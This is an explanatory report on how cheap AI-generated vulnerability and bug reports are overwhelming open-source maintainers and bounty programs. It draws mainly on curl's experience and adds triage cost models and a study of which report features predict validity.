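# Keeping channels for reporting AI flaws and security bugs useful when automated reports flood them

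## How reporting channels work and what cheap reports change

Software developers and AI companies learn about many flaws in their products from outsiders. A flaw is any weakness or harmful behavior of a system. In ordinary software, the flaws that matter most are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to breach security. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and much of the work of handling reports is telling the two apart. Flaws in AI models also include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and unsafe behavior that nobody provoked. A reporting channel is any way for an outsider to tell the developer about a flaw, such as a form, a mailbox, an issue tracker or a bounty platform. Reporting by someone who neither works for the developer nor tests under contract to it is usually called third-party disclosure.

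Most of these channels were set up when finding and writing up a flaw took skill and days of effort. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure, people without expertise can now use AI to find real vulnerabilities with little effort, and can just as easily produce convincing reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, call these baseless reports slop. In an AI-discovered report, the AI found the problem first, while in an AI-assisted report, a person ran into the problem and used AI to diagnose or describe it. The recipient still has to check both kinds.

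### Who reports and who receives

*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) lists several groups who report flaws: professional security researchers, users who run into bugs, contributors to the project, and manufacturers that build its code into their own products. It also remarks that anyone with a chatbot can now claim to be a researcher. Reporters' motives vary too, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, reminds maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that some incentives, occasionally cash, give people a reason not to report at all.

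The recipients differ widely in resources. QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, routed its security mail through one volunteer until June 2026, when the rising rate of reports forced the project to spread the work (Bennée, *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, 2026). Microsoft, by contrast, has a standing response center that handles thousands of reports a year from its own engineers and from outsiders (Microsoft, *Strengthening secure software at global scale*, 2026). Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run channels for other organizations and can do the first sorting for them. National agencies sometimes act as go-betweens.

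In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) draws on his years leading security for the Go programming language to describe a long-standing informal bargain between people who report vulnerabilities and the maintainers who receive the reports. The reporter supplies a rare insight and keeps it confidential until a fix is out. The maintainers acknowledge the report quickly, investigate it, keep the reporter posted and give credit. Maintainers can ignore an ordinary bug report without guilt, but they felt bound to look at every security report because ignoring one was shameful.

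### The life of a report

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is a convenient example, because the project, which maintains a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has written down every step. The reporter files the report on HackerOne, where a handful of trusted people can read it. One of them replies, so that the reporter knows a human has seen it. Companies get similar advice in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency and four partner organizations: reply within a fixed time, such as two to three business days.

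The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate, postpone or close. Someone checks whether the report repeats an earlier one and whether the behavior it describes breaks anything the project promised to protect. An accurate report can still fail the second check. In CNCF's example, a program runs only for users who already have full administrator rights, so an administrator-level action inside it is not a vulnerability.

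If the report hasn't been rejected, an expert tries to reproduce the failure. A reproducer, or proof of concept, is the code, input or list of steps that triggers it. A good one saves the recipient a great deal of work, but it doesn't always show how serious the failure is. Bennée describes a QEMU report of nearly 4,000 words that came with its own test program. The reader can eventually work out that tampering with the data stream that carries a running virtual machine from one host to another can make the receiving end abort. It is hard to tell whether that is a critical problem, and a specialist in that part of QEMU will probably have to look.

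At this point the curl team accepts or rejects the claim and explains any rejection. The confirmation rate is the share of reports that a recipient accepts as real. A false negative is a report of a real flaw that the channel rejects, blocks or never examines.

Accepted reports get a severity rating. curl uses four levels, from low to critical, based on how hard the flaw is to trigger, what access an attacker needs and what damage could follow. The reporter's own rating is a poor substitute. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that outsiders, human or automated, cannot see how a given organization deploys the software and often overstate the danger.

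How much secrecy a flaw gets also depends on its rating. curl fixes high and critical vulnerabilities in a private branch of the code, under an embargo, a period of secrecy while developers prepare a fix. It moves less severe ones to its public tracker. For an embargoed flaw, the team drafts an advisory and requests a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known vulnerability. It warns operating-system distributors no more than seven days before it releases the fix and announces the vulnerability. Afterwards it publishes the original report, as it does with reports it rejected.

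### Unpaid policies, bounties and forms for AI behavior

The simplest arrangement is a published disclosure policy without payment for reports. The developer states where to send reports, which tests outsiders may run and what they can expect in return, often including a promise not to sue people who act in good faith. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy, as CISA notes, and a US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies. curl has had this kind of policy since early 2026, when it stopped paying for reports after a flood of slop.

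A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models it as a market in which the vendor pays the bounties, triages the reports, and suffers the damage when an attacker exploits an unreported vulnerability. The sender usually loses nothing by submitting a wrong report, so a bounty can also reward guessing in bulk. People have always tried this, according to Bugcrowd founder Ellis in *Needle problem?* (2026), and AI has made it far easier.

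AI developers run bounties for their ordinary software and mostly handle reports about model behavior elsewhere. Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucinations. The company asks people to email safety issues and jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them. It has also opened a dedicated HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for these jailbreaks, while noting that developers and governments have no agreed scale for jailbreaks.

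OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March alongside its older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The newer program covers, among other things, text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, except in private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk, so the main bounty may be the wrong place to report alarming output from a chatbot.

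### Cheap to send, expensive to check

Any reporting channel is useful if most of what its experts examine is real, and if they examine most of the real flaws soon. The first condition protects the experts' time, and the second protects everyone who uses the product. The people who built the existing channels cared more about the second. Ellis recalls that Bugcrowd designed its triage queues so that a real vulnerability would never be missed. A false alarm wastes an hour, but missing a vulnerability means losing the bug report and the researcher's goodwill, and the next person to find the bug may not report it. Skilled people therefore examined every plausible report, which was feasible as long as plausible but wrong reports were rare.

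In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week on average, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. At that rate, a popular project's reports used to take 4 to 24 hours a week, already a lot for volunteers. A batch of 200 would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work for one person.

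These are an informed observer's round numbers, and the "hundreds" describe the worst-hit projects. Counts from individual projects show smaller but still steep rises. The OpenJS Foundation counted over 30 vulnerability reports to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, between December 15 and January 15, compared with a typical six or seven a month. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. Good figures for maintainer review hours are harder to find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes making these hours a standard item in accounts of AI bug-finding, arguing that they are the resource most likely to run short.

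Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer. A team can dismiss a made-up crash once someone finds that the function it names doesn't exist, but when a report correctly describes a real bug, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Polished writing no longer helps teams sort reports either. Careful writing often went with careful analysis, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), but AI now supplies the writing without the analysis.

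Sending a report takes almost no effort. Bennée writes that one QEMU reporter filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. At three hours each, they would occupy one person for nine weeks. Stenberg also quotes a calculation by the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, so each finding would cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to check. The vendor has an interest in such a comparison, and raw scan findings are not the same as submitted reports, but even a much smaller gap would overwhelm a volunteer team.

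The sender can do the checking instead. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe such a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. AI tools produced thousands of raw findings, but the six open-source projects involved received only 99 reports, all checked beforehand and sent privately. Most outside reporters have far fewer resources.

Valsorda goes further, concluding that if maintainers can run the same models as the reporters, an outside report gives them nothing that is hard to get, and a security inbox is about as noisy as a model's raw output. Missing a report would then do much less harm than Ellis supposes, because the maintainers' own scan could find the same flaw. This seems right for reports of flaws that AI discovered in code the maintainers actually scan. The argument is weaker for projects without the time or money to scan, and weaker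 still for an AI-assisted report from a user who hit the problem in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to examine reports and each report takes 3 hours, so it can examine 13 a week. Suppose too that it cannot tell which reports are valid before examining them, and that every valid report describes a different flaw. If *N* reports arrive in a week, where *N* is more than 13, and a share *p* of them is valid, the team leaves on average *p* × (*N* − 13) real flaws unexamined.

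| Reports per week | Share valid | Real flaws reported | Real flaws examined | Real flaws left unexamined | Expert hours per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 60 |
| 40 | 15% | 6 | 1.95 | 4.05 | 20 |

With 3 reports a week, the team finishes in nine hours and misses nothing. With 40 reports at 5% valid, roughly the rate Axios gives for curl in 2025, it works all week and finds about two real flaws every three weeks. With 40 reports at 15% valid, the team finds as many real flaws per hour as it did with 3 reports, so the channel looks as healthy as before if judged only by the reports the experts review. But four real flaws a week go unexamined, three times as many as at 5%.

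The backlog grows by 27 reports every week. If the team takes reports in order of arrival, one that arrives after ten weeks of growth waits about 21 weeks for its turn.

A filter that removes half of the invalid reports and no valid ones would leave about 0.8 real flaws a week unexamined in the 5% channel. It would leave about 2.6 in the 15% channel, still more than the 5% channel leaves with no filter. With a perfect filter, the team could examine every valid report in either channel, since even six take only 18 hours. But if the valid share rises until all 40 reports are real, a filter has nothing to remove and 27 real flaws a week go unexamined. The team then needs more hours, quicker checks or a decision about which flaws can wait. Adding hours is a poor way to handle mostly invalid reports. Tripling the team's time to 120 hours would clear all 40 reports, but at 5% valid, 114 of those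 hours would go to invalid ones.

Invalid reports and too many valid reports are therefore separate problems that need different remedies. Duplicates fall between the two, because a duplicate can be correct but add nothing new. Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that an estimated 30% of the first few thousand reports at Akrites, a Linux Foundation hub that pools AI-found vulnerabilities, were duplicates.

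Microsoft's recent figures, which Ellis relays from a conference talk by Joe Miller, look most like the third row of the table, with a far higher share of valid reports. Submissions rose tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix fell from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist, so reports with nothing to fix now take at least 2,400 hours a month. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports, they would have taken about 420 hours even at the 42% peak. The other 7,600 reports a month presumably describe something that needs work, so filtering out slop will not reduce their number.

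## What open-source maintainers have experienced

curl is the easiest project to follow, because Stenberg has published counts of its security reports since early 2024, on his blog and in a newsletter called *Daniel's week*. In 2025 most of what curl received was junk. Since the spring of 2026 most reports have described something real, and the team has struggled with how many there are.

### Three kinds of report

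The curl team sorts reports into three kinds. Baseless reports describe a failure that doesn't happen or object to behavior that the documentation already explains. Others identify a real bug that gives an attacker nothing useful, which the team calls "just a bug". The rest describe vulnerabilities.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a baseless report that curl received in May 2025. The report claimed a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

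A report from September 2025 was a borderline case between a bug and a vulnerability. Security researcher Joshua Rogers had found a security mistake in curl's code for an old, specialized way of logging in to file servers. The mistake was real, but according to Stenberg, another bug in the same code prevented attackers from reaching it. The team issued no CVE and deleted the feature.

On September 15, 2026, curl received a report of its most serious recent vulnerability, the first since October 2023 that the team rated high severity. If curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in rare conditions, could then run its own code on the victim's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

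Confirmed vulnerabilities create the most work. Maintainers have to write a patch and an advisory, and find out when the mistake entered the code. The curl project also maintains three older versions for users who cannot upgrade. When it published 24 vulnerabilities in October 2026, those older versions needed 55 separate patches, according to *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026.

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on how much risk it poses. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that in curl's public tracker, the label for "no vulnerability" covers both reports with no security risk and reports whose risk is too small to count as low severity. The team can therefore change its confirmation rate by changing the threshold for low severity.

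### Better-looking junk

Stenberg first complained about AI-written reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Until then, reports from people guessing in the hope of a bounty had been easy to recognize and had taken little time. Stenberg counted 415 reports since curl began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019. Of these, 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and 274 (66%) were neither.

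Stenberg worried that AI was making worthless reports look better. A report from December 28, 2023 claimed a buffer overflow, a common and often dangerous memory error, in curl's WebSocket code. It was well written, proposed a fix and came from a user with a decent record on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow, then spent part of the day asking the reporter questions and getting invented answers. He closed the report that afternoon, after spending far more time on it than a cruder one would have taken.

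In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop. He suspected AI in many others but could not prove it. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be vulnerabilities, down from 15% in the earlier count. Reports still averaged only about two a week, although eight had arrived in the week before he wrote.

Each report took three or four of the seven people on the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in twenty was real, the team spent 30 to 240 hours per real vulnerability. Stenberg works on curl full time and had time for some of this work, but some of his colleagues might have three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could take up their whole week's time.

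Security reports to the curl project increased through the autumn. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) said the project was receiving three or four a week in September. Twelve arrived on HackerOne in the week before the December 20, 2025 issue of *Daniel's week*, and the team confirmed none of them. Stenberg said at the FOSDEM conference on February 1, 2026 that one report in six used to be real, but that this had dropped to one in 20 or 30.

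AI was finding real flaws in curl during the same months. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent the first accurate vulnerability report that, as far as Stenberg could tell, came from AI. Rogers and Stanislav Fort, of the security company Aisle, then sent lists of possible problems that their AI tools had found. The lists grew to 809 items, and *Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025 says that the team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Most of the fixed problems were ordinary bugs. Many of the items the team dismissed still contained some insight, and obvious false alarms were rare.

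So the same seven people were receiving both useful and unhelpful reports made with AI, and the useful ones came from skilled users of good tools. *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025 records that all three vulnerabilities curl was preparing to announce had come from AI-powered tools. If everyone had obeyed a rule against AI-found reports, the project would have received none of the three.

### Declarations, bans and ridicule

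curl tried several ways to discourage bad reports before it gave up its bounty. In May 2025 it began asking reporters to say whether they had used AI. Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. The question had a further weakness, since an honest yes did not make a report wrong. Even in January 2024 Stenberg had pointed out that people with little English might reasonably use AI to describe a real flaw.

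In the same month, Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted what the team judged to be slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025), comparing the reports to the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock a server offline. But a banned reporter could open another account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable, which matters to established researchers but hardly at all to someone with a new account.

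Public shaming worked a little better. Stenberg kept a public list of AI-generated slop reports, which had 21 entries by July 2025. He said at FOSDEM that exposure had some effect but did not end the reports. It also hurt people who may have meant well. *Daniel's week* of January 16, 2026 describes a long exchange with a reporter who said that Stenberg's ridicule had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, because he had published only an alias, but he admitted that the reporter might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still defended mocking people who report bugs they do not understand and cannot reproduce.

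Many of these reporters believed they were helping. They had asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability, received something that looked like one and reported it. Threats do little to deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong, and Stenberg conceded in July 2025 that ending bounty payments might not stop them either.

### The end of the bounty and a month on GitHub

In the second week of January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. By January 16, it had received 20 submissions. The bounty ended on January 31, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments, according to Stenberg's announcement. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg thought was why reporters labeled everything critical.

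curl also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub, where it keeps its code. That lasted a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, lists what went wrong. The team could not publish rejected reports, label slop for its statistics or leave notes that the reporter couldn't read. GitHub also sent the full text of each confidential report by email, with no way to turn this off. Ordinary email would have been worse, since the team would have lost track of which cases were open. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying.

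February's numbers are hard to interpret because curl had ended its bounty and moved reporting to GitHub on the same day. Stenberg said on February 4 that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By February 12 fewer reports were coming in, though some slop was reaching the new inbox, and by February 25 he wrote that the flood had largely stopped. He thought the move to GitHub might be part of the reason, because some reporters perhaps hadn't found the new address yet.

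### Good reports, and too many of them

The flood returned in March, but the reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The confirmation rate was back at 15 to 16%, slightly above its level before the slop, and many more of the remaining reports described real bugs. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use.

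A reader asked Stenberg, who posts as bagder, what curl had done to improve the quality of reports so suddenly. He replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer leaves out that curl had ended its bounty a month earlier, which may have driven off some people who were guessing for money. But the change in tooling is a better explanation, because good reports increased as bad ones disappeared, and removing a reward would not by itself bring in more good reports.

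In *The pressure*, written in late May, Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The project published a record 18 vulnerabilities with its June release, accepted no reports during a month-long pause in July, and set a new record of 24 published vulnerabilities in October. It then received about ten reports a day for several consecutive days. *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 says that Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, fixing and dismissing these reports, and that the team decided to make the less serious ones public.

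| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in all, under 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | "a small fraction" |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than 1 a day | not given |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | not given |
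| Week to November 21, 2026 | 8 | none |

Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between the start of 2026 and November 17, according to Stenberg. Its bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. The totals aren't fully comparable, because the 2026 figure includes flaws from audits and scans that curl had agreed to. Aisle alone accounts for 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year. Still, curl went from confirming about one vulnerability a month to seven or eight.

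By late November, the October peak had passed. *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 reports eight submissions in a week, none of them a vulnerability. It also notes a growing number of AI-found bug reports that make no security claim, so some reporters are now doing part of the sorting themselves. On December 5, however, curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and was still receiving what Stenberg called "quite a large amount" of reports.

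### Forty-five findings from one scanner

In November, curl received a batch of reports that were accurate but overstated. They came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had used it to find September's high-severity flaw, so a curl maintainer signed the project up in late October. On November 5, the project received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

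In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that every finding had its own write-up and reproducer, and many came with a suggested patch. He posted them to the public tracker one at a time over several days to spare his colleagues the shock of getting them all at once. The maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, including one that called curl's correct behavior a flaw and suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

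An earlier, smaller AI scan had a similar result. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, ran it on curl's code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations already described in curl's documentation.

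| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real vulnerability | Just a bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

OSS Scanner had a smaller share of its findings confirmed as vulnerabilities than the people who reported to curl before 2024, but 41 of its 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing, compared with 34% of the earlier reports. A project that tracks only confirmed vulnerabilities cannot tell a channel full of invented bugs from one full of real but minor bugs. Even minor bugs take time to fix, and eleven of the 41 problems were still open two weeks after the email.

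The scanner also shows why curl can't simply reject such a source. It found the worst flaw in three years and then 45 issues Stenberg considered trivial, and in September nobody could have known which kind of finding would come next. He has said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay at this level. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, all rated low, and *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 says the team postponed them until after its next release.

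Stenberg also points out that no user has run into most of these bugs. People usually report a problem because curl did something unexpected while they were using it. A model can try combinations of options that no real application would use, and then describe the result as a security hole.

### How far curl's figures can be compared

Partly for that reason, curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg said in October that he wanted to refuse more reports of flaws that could not hurt any real user. The team had considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities, but the CVE system has an appeals process through which someone else can assign a number to a real vulnerability if curl refuses. The team's main option is therefore to classify borderline reports as ordinary bugs.

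A finding that counted as a vulnerability in April might not have counted in November. Under the old standard, OSS Scanner's 11% would compare better with the spring's 15 to 16%, and the year's total would probably be higher than 81. The change in standard does not explain the fall in 2025, which happened before the change and was far too large to result from it.

The channels for reports also changed. In the December week when all twelve HackerOne reports failed, the team was receiving good reports through other channels, including email, so the rate on HackerOne understated what outsiders were contributing. Since late October, most reports have gone straight to GitHub's public tracker, where reporters often don't mention security in the title. Stenberg says the reports have become harder to count.

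Many reports were still wrong in 2026, even if "slop is gone." Stenberg says that, on average, about 43% of reports earlier in the year were "just a bug." If the April confirmation rate was typical, roughly two in five reports were neither a bug nor a vulnerability. Many of these were presumably duplicates or misunderstandings of unclear documentation, which are much less irritating than invented crashes but still take time to close.

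### Other projects

In April, Stenberg asked other maintainers whether they were seeing the same rise in good reports. People from 27 other projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Python, Firefox, Django and HAProxy. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen a rise were the most likely to answer. The poll shows that curl's experience is common, but not how common. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, and he saw no real slowdown in reports there in July, while curl was accepting none.

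Linux kernel maintainers complain more about duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his advice that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too, and should read the documentation and write a patch before getting in touch. curl also gets duplicates, some strikingly detailed, but Stenberg's main difficulty is deciding whether a correct report describes a vulnerability.

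Patches help less than Torvalds' advice implies, at least at curl. In February, Stenberg said that AI-written fixes were never good. By November, a few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

Other projects were still receiving junk reports. In the same month as Torvalds' complaint, GitHub's bounty team was getting floods of reports that lacked a proof of concept, described attacks that worked only in theory, or covered findings that its published rules excluded. Jarom Brown, a security engineer there, said that programs across the industry had the same trouble. GitHub still paid for reports and curl did not, which may explain part of the difference. But bounties cannot be the only cause of junk reports. At Stenberg's FOSDEM talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty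 said that its junk reports had risen by 600%, and asked what to do when there was no bounty to end.

### What the work does to people

Stenberg's accounts of the slop period are mostly angry. He wrote of the emotional toll of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities", and in talks since then he has mentioned the burnout of having to say "this isn't real" many times a day. Later reports were better and no longer felt insulting, but they added to his workload. In May 2026, after years of 50-hour weeks, he was working more than ever and spending almost all his time on security reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was also concerned for his colleagues, and thought he might soon have to cut back.

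He describes the pressure as mainly mental. It is unpleasant to leave possible vulnerabilities unexamined overnight when the software runs on billions of devices, and new reports arrive before the team has dealt with the old ones. In October he wrote that all of curl's key maintainers were strained and overloaded, and that the project was making changes to survive.

People often advise him to ignore the AI reports. In October he answered that most of them are accurate, and that leaving real vulnerabilities unfixed would betray curl's users. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases. He has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he doesn't have much hope that they will.

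The reports also displace other work. During the July pause, the maintainers went back to features, documentation and contributions that had been waiting for months, and Stenberg wrote that it reminded them why they enjoy open source. Within days, they agreed that they felt relieved.

Reporters have suffered as well. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, said organizations were taking far longer to review legitimate reports and act on them. He said he could not see himself continuing to send original research to some programs he had helped for a decade, because they no longer distinguished him from someone with no track record.

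curl has had one piece of good luck. With most reports now in public view, newcomers can pick up a bug and fix it, often with AI's help. By November 21 the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Stenberg welcomes them, though he now spends more of his time reviewing what they send.

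## Which features of a report still show that it is real

Maintainers would have much less trouble with volume if they could tell a real report from a false one before spending hours on it. Polish and completeness used to help because, according to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, writing a convincing report required understanding the code, reproducing the problem, building a proof of concept and explaining the impact. Chatbots now let people produce convincing reports without doing that work, and readers are easily misled. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which people consistently preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

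*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two public reports from early 2026. The first went to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser. It listed ten security findings, supposedly those left after several AI agents had removed false positives. One finding depended on an attacker controlling the web address from which the program fetches its templates, but that address is fixed in the code. The project dismissed the findings as inaccurate. The second report went to OpenSSL. Its sender admitted to being no expert on RISC-V, the type of processor concerned, but explained what a check for missing encryption keys was meant to do and how the code did the opposite. A maintainer confirmed the mistake and promised a fix and a test.

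AI had found the problems in both reports. The less polished one was more useful because it made a single claim that a maintainer could check against a few lines of code.

### What 120,918 bug reports show

Liu's team also measured which features of a report correlate with the bug being real. They took the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages, kept the 376 with a moderate number of issues, picked 100 at random and added the Linux kernel. These projects received 120,918 bug reports between January 2024 and September 2026.

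For each report, a language model recorded whether the reporter had visibly used AI and for what, how complete the report was, and whether the maintainers had accepted the bug. A second model then did the same, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. This procedure can miss mistakes that both models made.

Liu and colleagues found visible AI involvement in 3,000 reports. Such reports rose from 0.7% of all bug reports in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but the total number stayed fairly stable, so these public trackers had nothing like the flood in curl's security inbox. Of the 3,000 reports, 2,508 were AI-assisted and 396, nearly all of them from 2026, were AI-discovered. Maintainers only suspected AI in the other 96. About half of the AI-discovered reports came from reading source code, while 70% of the AI-assisted ones came from someone using the software.

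The researchers measured completeness by looking for seven items: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the problem, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software version and environment. They rated 51% of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34% of the others. Part of this gap exists because AI-involved reports are concentrated in certain projects and recent months. Within the same project and quarter, the gap was 8.7 percentage points.

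Among reports on which maintainers had reached a verdict, 61% of AI-involved ones were valid, compared with 51% of the others. The same adjustment, comparing reports within the same project and quarter, reduces the difference to −0.37 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI-involved reports were more complete than others but about as likely to be valid.

What the reporter used AI for mattered more. The table gives odds ratios from the team's analysis of 68,773 reports with verdicts, adjusted for project, quarter and whether AI discovered the bug. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, while a ratio of 2.25 would raise a report's chance of being valid from 50% to 69%.

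| Feature of the report | Share valid, before adjustment | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped to reproduce or test the problem | 81% | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 |
| AI helped to diagnose it | 66% | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 |
| AI helped to write the report | 64% | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |
| High completeness (compared with medium) | 60% | 1.59 | 1.43–1.76 |
| Low completeness (compared with medium) | 38% | 0.56 | 0.51–0.63 |
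| Affected component missing | 36% | 0.67 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Steps to reproduce missing | 45% | 0.83 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Version and environment missing | 55% | 1.01 | 0.94–1.07 |

Help with reproduction has the highest ratio among the uses of AI, and help with writing has no detectable association with validity. One plausible reason is that an attempt to reproduce a crash can fail, which may lead the reporter to drop the report, while a request for a well-written description always succeeds. But careful people may also be more likely to test their claims, with or without AI, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The estimate is also imprecise because only about 265 of the AI-assisted reports used AI to help with reproduction.

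Complete fields are still associated with real reports in the table. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because only about 2% of the reports behind those ratios visibly involved AI. The association therefore mostly describes reports with no sign of AI, and it may weaken as more reporters use a model to fill in the form.

Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the reproducers that AI had written, compared with 5.14% of the others. The AI figure is based on only eight rejections out of 34 reproducers. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be very different. People had also openly attributed these reproducers to AI, which may have made maintainers more suspicious.

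A report with a bad reproducer can still describe a real bug. Even in reports they accepted as valid, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes.

The study is also limited as evidence about security reports because it covers public trackers, while many vulnerabilities are reported privately. It counts only AI use that somebody mentioned or suspected. By April 2026, Stenberg was seeing signs of AI in almost every security report to curl, so the study's comparison group probably also contains many AI-written reports, which would hide differences between the groups.

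The trend over time is also uncertain. Among AI-involved reports with verdicts, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter. Over the same period, the share without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers settle the obviously correct reports first, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

### Why bounty programs reject reports

Most of the reports in Liu's study describe ordinary bugs. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 9,942 security reports that programs on HackerOne had made public. The programs had ruled 1,400 of them invalid. The researchers asked GPT-5 to decide from the text alone whether each report was valid.

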